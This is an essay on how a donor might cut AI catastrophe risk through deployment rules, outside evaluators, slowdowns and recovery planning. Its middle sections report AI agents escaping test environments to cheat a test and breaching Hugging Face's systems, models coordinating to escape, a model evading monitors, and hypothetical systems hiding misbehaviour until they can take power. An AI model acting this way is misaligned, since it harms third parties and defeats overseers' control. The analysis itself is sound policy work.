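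Good safeguards cost money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that stricter security brought significant costs and delays. OpenAI can afford this, but a smaller company might skip the monitoring to avoid the expense. A law that required monitoring everywhere would remove the advantage of skipping it, and developers and their customers, rather than the donor, would pay for the monitoring.

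Some laws also apply to companies that have not volunteered. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the EU market, wherever the company selling them is based. In the earlier example, though, losing a fifth of the $10 billion would lower the value of release from $4.7 billion to $2.8 billion, so the company would still release its system elsewhere. The power would have more effect if the company cared about its reputation with other regulators, or if it fixed the system to avoid losing the European market.

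New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This information can help everyone judge the danger more accurately, but the developer still decides whether to deploy.

The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves deployment decisions to the developers. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these steps are voluntary and the accord signalled no government regulation for now. If six of the ten developers in the earlier example halved their chances of a reckless deployment, the chance of at least one would fall from 89% to 78%, a relative cut of 12%.

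A donor might achieve more by funding checks on promises that already have legal force. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company about its safety and security decisions. The nonprofit that OpenAI grew out of kept full control over this narrow area. Paying lawyers and researchers to check whether OpenAI is keeping those commitments would probably cost far less than passing a new law, but would affect only one developer.

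### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators could make decision-makers' beliefs more accurate in ways ordinary tests can't, because they could examine how a model was trained and talk to the people who trained it.

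OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

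The evaluators have some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But thezvi argues that the evaluators have far less access than an employee. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they can talk only to certain people. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

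None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the job most closely connected to deployment decisions. A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, since it would include information about how test results affect release decisions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They know the subject from working closely with outside evaluators, but their dispute with the company is a reason for some caution.

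Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who could lose a much larger contract with a company might hesitate to recommend that the company cancel a release.

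Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. The donor's $10 million could fund evaluators at these nonprofits, who would depend on the company for access but not for money.

Their methods would also be immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, and called the situation "a mess". Access to training records may help evaluators interpret test results, but nobody has yet shown how often it would change a decision to release.

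### Systems that nobody decided to release

The main objection to targeting deployment decisions is that a system may gain influence before anyone decides to release it, for example by breaking out of its test environment. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment" and accepts that deployment isn't always a single event. But he thinks the greater risk comes from people choosing to use systems that appear to behave well.

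In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, some of them left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test. No customer had access to the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to give them any influence over the outside world. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of real organisations.

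These incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and nothing about them suggests a plan to disempower anyone. But they show that a law covering only public releases can miss dangerous systems, because a licensing body would have received no application that it could refuse.

People at OpenAI still made decisions that mattered. Not For Private Gain lists several: how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do on learning that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume the tests after a partial fix. The donor could try to improve all of these decisions with the tools she would use on a release, such as outside evaluators and liability, but she would have to apply them earlier.

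Monitoring looks promising here. OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through its newer monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence on its own, because monitors designed after an incident should be able to catch that incident. A real case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet without permission, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later.

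IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November safety policy, reports that the company can now stop all output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. This helps only if a monitor notices the problem, which may not always happen because GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading some monitors.

A company also uses its own model for a long period between testing and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. Staff can connect the model to the internet, their messages and the company's code, so the risk is higher than during research. If OpenAI had kept using a model like GPT-6.1 Astra internally, cancelling the public release would have removed only part of the danger.

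Deployment decisions may soon matter more. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays Axios reporting that some of the next models at OpenAI and Anthropic may never reach the public because they are harder to control. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, though neither company has decided to do so for all of them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risk. If the strongest models stay in-house, a law about public releases will cover fewer of the most dangerous systems.

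Public releases still determine how far a system spreads. After a release, millions of people use the system in ways its developer never tested and connect it to banks, hospitals and power grids, which may come to depend on it. Each new use could expose the system to a situation in which it seeks power, and might make people slower to switch it off. Outsiders also have the most leverage at release, because the company needs customers and market access from them.

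The donor can allow for this when she compares projects. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. She could spend her $10 million on a campaign for a licensing law that would halve that chance at all ten developers and has a 10% chance of passing. Or she could fund a team of independent evaluators who would halve the chance at one developer, though this is optimistic given the access evaluators have now. The campaign cuts the probability of the fourth premise by 3.8% on average and the evaluators cut it by 3.0%, so the campaign looks better.

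If public releases account for 70% of each developer's chance of causing such a failure, and internal use, training and testing account for the rest, a law that covered only public releases would reduce that chance from 10% to 6.5% instead of 5%. The campaign's average reduction would fall to 2.5%, while evaluators who could examine every stage would still achieve 3.0%. The donor would do better to fund the evaluators, or to ask the campaign to add internal use to its bill.

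## Targeting development itself and recovery after failures

Rules about release and internal use only matter once somebody can build a dangerous system. The donor could act earlier and target Carlsmith's first two premises, by trying to stop or delay APS systems or by making people less eager to build them. She could also act much later and target his fifth premise, by helping people regain control after a major failure.

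### Halting, slowing and substituting

A halt would stop anyone from training AI systems beyond some limit. A slowdown would let training continue, but with waiting periods, caps on computing power or safety conditions that take time to meet. Either would make it less likely that people can build APS systems by 2070. The donor could instead encourage systems that don't plan or that lack strategic awareness. This targets the second premise, because a company that can get the same work from narrow tools has less reason to build an APS system.

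Substituting narrow tools for APS systems would require the least sacrifice, since people would keep many of the benefits of AI. But usefulness is only one of Carlsmith's reasons for putting the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems at 80%. He also thinks that the available training techniques may push developers towards APS systems, and that planning and strategic awareness may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants them. Cheaper narrow tools wouldn't change either. Companies already compete to sell agents that finish long jobs by themselves, so his 80% now looks low.

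Halting development is the most demanding approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposed that governments halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues all work at MIRI, whose Technical Governance Team explains that the agreement would mainly limit the scale of training and restrict certain research. A few months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) used arms control treaties as a model and suggested an international body to monitor AI development. Scher acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

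### Why MIRI changed its target

MIRI used to work mainly on alignment. It focused on theory from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017, but at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities, to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

It gave two reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week.

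In the donor's terms, MIRI switched because it came to think alignment was too expensive a premise to attack, not because it thought a halt was cheap. It described its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Suppose it thought $10 million of alignment research had a 0.1% chance of averting catastrophe and $10 million of campaigning had a 0.3% chance. Campaigning would be the better choice because it would be three times as likely to work, even though it would almost certainly fail.

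The donor should check the numbers behind this decision before copying it. One MIRI staff member dissented, arguing that research was what the organization did best and that governments needed technical work on safety standards. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their lack of success is weak evidence that no such approach will work. If the commenter is right, $10 million spent on new approaches might achieve more than MIRI expected.

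### What people did about slowing down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A week later it had more than 1,300.

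The letter's signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the request as preparation for future coordination, and Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. A signature therefore required nothing of a company at the time. The letter is better evidence that many insiders expect to want a way to slow development than that they would use it.

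Each company also has a reason not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Still, OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. So a leading company can tolerate a delay of some weeks, but a year's delay would be harder to accept.

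In September Anthropic's chief executive called for more than that in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had seen little use for a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He now believed that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

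The governments whose support Amodei needed weren't interested. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to keep China out of AI governance and preserve American dominance.

Their actions have been more mixed. Fortune reports that export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. The Trump administration will evidently hold back a model that worries it, though it won't slow the whole industry. It has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A memo that MIRI updated in October collects statements showing that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017.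 The donor might therefore find it cheaper to build on controls that officials already use than to campaign for a general halt.

On 30 November Amodei suggested principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. It had also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, although no incident had forced it to (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

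*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would delay AI development. Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and one of 60–90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they show why the donor shouldn't assume that a pause causes a delay of the same length.

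Others want much stronger limits on AI development. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and would prefer an immediate pause while the United States negotiates with China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). More than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter seeking a moratorium in 2025, the Center for AI Safety reported. The donor can't tell from any of this how much it would cost to pass such a law. Companies have volunteered delays of weeks, but a delay of years would need the support of governments, which have so far refused.

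### Delay and the 2070 cut-off

Suppose a campaign delays APS systems enough to lower the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 55%. This lowers the total risk by 15%. Of the 10,000 futures, 1,000 fewer have APS systems by 2070, and 79 of the 514 catastrophes no longer happen.

But people in those 1,000 futures might build APS systems in 2073 instead. If the systems are just as dangerous then, the donor has only delayed the 79 catastrophes until after Carlsmith's forecast ends. People would get some extra years of life, which is worth having, but she would have paid for a 15% cut in risk without reducing the risk at all.

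The cut-off can also hide a benefit. If developers would otherwise build APS systems in 2030, delaying them until 2040 leaves the first premise just as true, so by Carlsmith's chain the ten extra years would seem to achieve nothing at this premise. By the same reasoning, the earlier example's delay from 2069 to 2071 would seem to remove the risk entirely, but the donor would almost certainly prefer the ten-year delay.

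She can avoid both mistakes by starting from the point at which APS systems become feasible. On Carlsmith's figures the risk is then 7.9%, and the lasting value of a delay is how much it reduces that risk. The extra time could make three premises less likely to hold. Researchers could make more progress on alignment, regulators could write better rules for deployment, and governments could prepare for failures.

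In the earlier example of alignment research, the researchers had a 20% chance of finishing with four years left, and each extra year added five percentage points. Amodei's extra year or two would raise that chance to 25% or 30%, so their chance of failing would fall from 80% to 75% or 70%, a relative reduction of 6% to 12.5%. A two-month delay would add less than one percentage point to their chance of finishing, and a three-day delay would add about 0.04.

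The benefit of a slowdown comes from safety research gaining on capabilities, which assumes the slowdown doesn't hold back safety research too. A cap on all large training runs might deprive alignment researchers of the models they need to study. Amodei's waiting period has an exception for safety work, so researchers could use a new model to improve alignment while the company waited to use it for anything else. The donor should look for such an exception in any proposal.

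A permanent halt to advanced AI development would remove the risk, but few people want one. MIRI says it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and Soares has suggested that researchers work on enhancing human intelligence first. If an existential catastrophe means the loss of humanity's potential, giving up advanced AI forever might come close to being one.

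### Objections to slowing down

Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Suppose a two-year delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 7.9% to 7.1%, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would then save about 64 million lives on average. If AI medicine would have saved 20 million lives a year, the delay would also lead to 40 million deaths. If it would have saved 40 million a year, the delay would lead to 80 million deaths, more than it prevented. A donor who counts future generations will find a temporary delay much more attractive.

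Less careful developers could also use the time to catch up. Suppose a delay lets alignment researchers cut the third premise's probability by a tenth, but more companies can build APS systems by the time it ends, which raises the fourth from 65% to 72%. The two changes nearly cancel, since 0.9 × 72/65 is almost 1. Amodei would guard against this with controls on chip exports to China and better protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland doubts that the US lead is anywhere near long enough for the slowdown he wants, so he thinks the slowdown probably needs an agreement with China.

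Slowing development also raises the question of who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei called for a slowdown. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leader in front. Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and a public agency could answer part of his objection. But an agency able to stop any large training run in the world would also be very powerful, and somebody would have to restrain it.

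These objections are weaker against a short slowdown shared by several companies than against a long one, but there is also less reason to expect much benefit from the short one.

### Recovering from a failure

The fifth premise is false if people regain control after AI systems have done around a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith calls this correction, and thinks it could well succeed. A system can be better than people at some tasks without being able to do everything, and its chance of taking power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as its own abilities. By the time APS systems exist, people should have better defences than today's, including trustworthy AI systems. Misaligned systems may also compete with one another.

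He lists what a system might need to take power, such as money, computing power, secrecy, human helpers and control of automated factories or weapons. Each of these gives people something to defend. Banks can look for suspicious accounts, data centres can check who is renting their machines, and power companies can keep equipment that people can run by hand. The donor could also pay for joint exercises in which governments and companies practise responding to an incident, so they know in advance who has the authority to shut something down.

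A working response plan would help whatever caused the failure, whether a developer misjudged a test, ignored a warning or lost control of a system before release. Much of this work would also help against criminals who use obedient AI systems for hacking. Nearly all the routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's chain misses still pass through this premise, so lowering its probability has a pass-through close to 100%, provided the work is effective against the most dangerous systems.

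That condition is hard to meet, because a recovery plan is the last defence and has to deal with failures the others didn't stop. Suppose half of major failures involve systems of modest ability, which go on to disempower humanity 10% of the time, and half involve very capable ones, which do so 70% of the time. The average is Carlsmith's 40%. Halving the 10% to 5% lowers the average to 37.5%, a relative cut of 6%. Cutting the 70% by a tenth, to 63%, lowers the average to 36.5%, a relative cut of 9%. Practising for the kinds of incident people have already seen could greatly improve their response to the first group but do little about the second.

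Carlsmith also expects people to learn as they go. Weak systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where somebody will notice, so warning shots should come early. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign agreements. He points to the reactions to nuclear accidents and to the fact that people have mostly refrained from human cloning.

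But warnings may become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will catch, even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. People could then conclude that the early systems failed because they weren't intelligent enough. People may also understand a warning and fail to act on it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientists had begun to agree on the problem by the 1980s, yet it was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote in 2021.

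The incidents of summer 2026 were an early test of this idea. On 3 September, state legislators wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". In *STATEMENT* (2026), his response to the employees' letter, Congressman Gottheimer cites them as a reason for mandatory rules. By the end of November, the incidents had contributed to a voluntary accord, new outside evaluators and several proposed laws. This response was faster than the response to climate change, but weaker than Carlsmith's hopeful scenario requires. The incidents did little damage, so a worse one might prompt a stronger response.

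Speed also matters, because if AI helps to build its successors quickly, people have less time between a warning and a system they can't contain. Carlsmith adds that some misaligned systems might behave well for years and act only once others had caused enough disruption. People might then have to share power with systems they couldn't remove. He considers that situation already dire and doubts it would be stable.

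### A brake that people can use later

One kind of project targets both development and recovery. If governments won't agree to a moratorium now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if they later decide to. The employees who signed the July letter asked for something similar. Alaga and Schuett had already suggested one way to trigger the switch in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause too.

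The donor can value such a brake without assuming that anyone will use it. If it has a 30% chance of being ready and in use when a serious warning comes, and using it would cut the remaining risk by 20%, the expected cut is 6%. It also imposes few burdens until then. Its weakness is that people may decide not to use it, because the competition that discourages companies from slowing down today would remain after a warning.

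### Why few people target the last premise

The sixth premise would be false only if people lost power permanently and the future went well anyway. Someone might expect that outcome if they believe any sufficiently intelligent system will discover what is right and do it. MIRI's founders held a version of this belief in 2000, when they set out to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky soon decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Carlsmith argues against this belief using the example of a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't make it try to win.

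He allows that systems might treat people well for other reasons, such as the benefits of cooperation, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this when they are much stronger than people. The donor's money would do more good at the third premise than in research into making AI systems kind even if they take control, because anyone who could reliably instil that much kindness could probably also train them not to take control.
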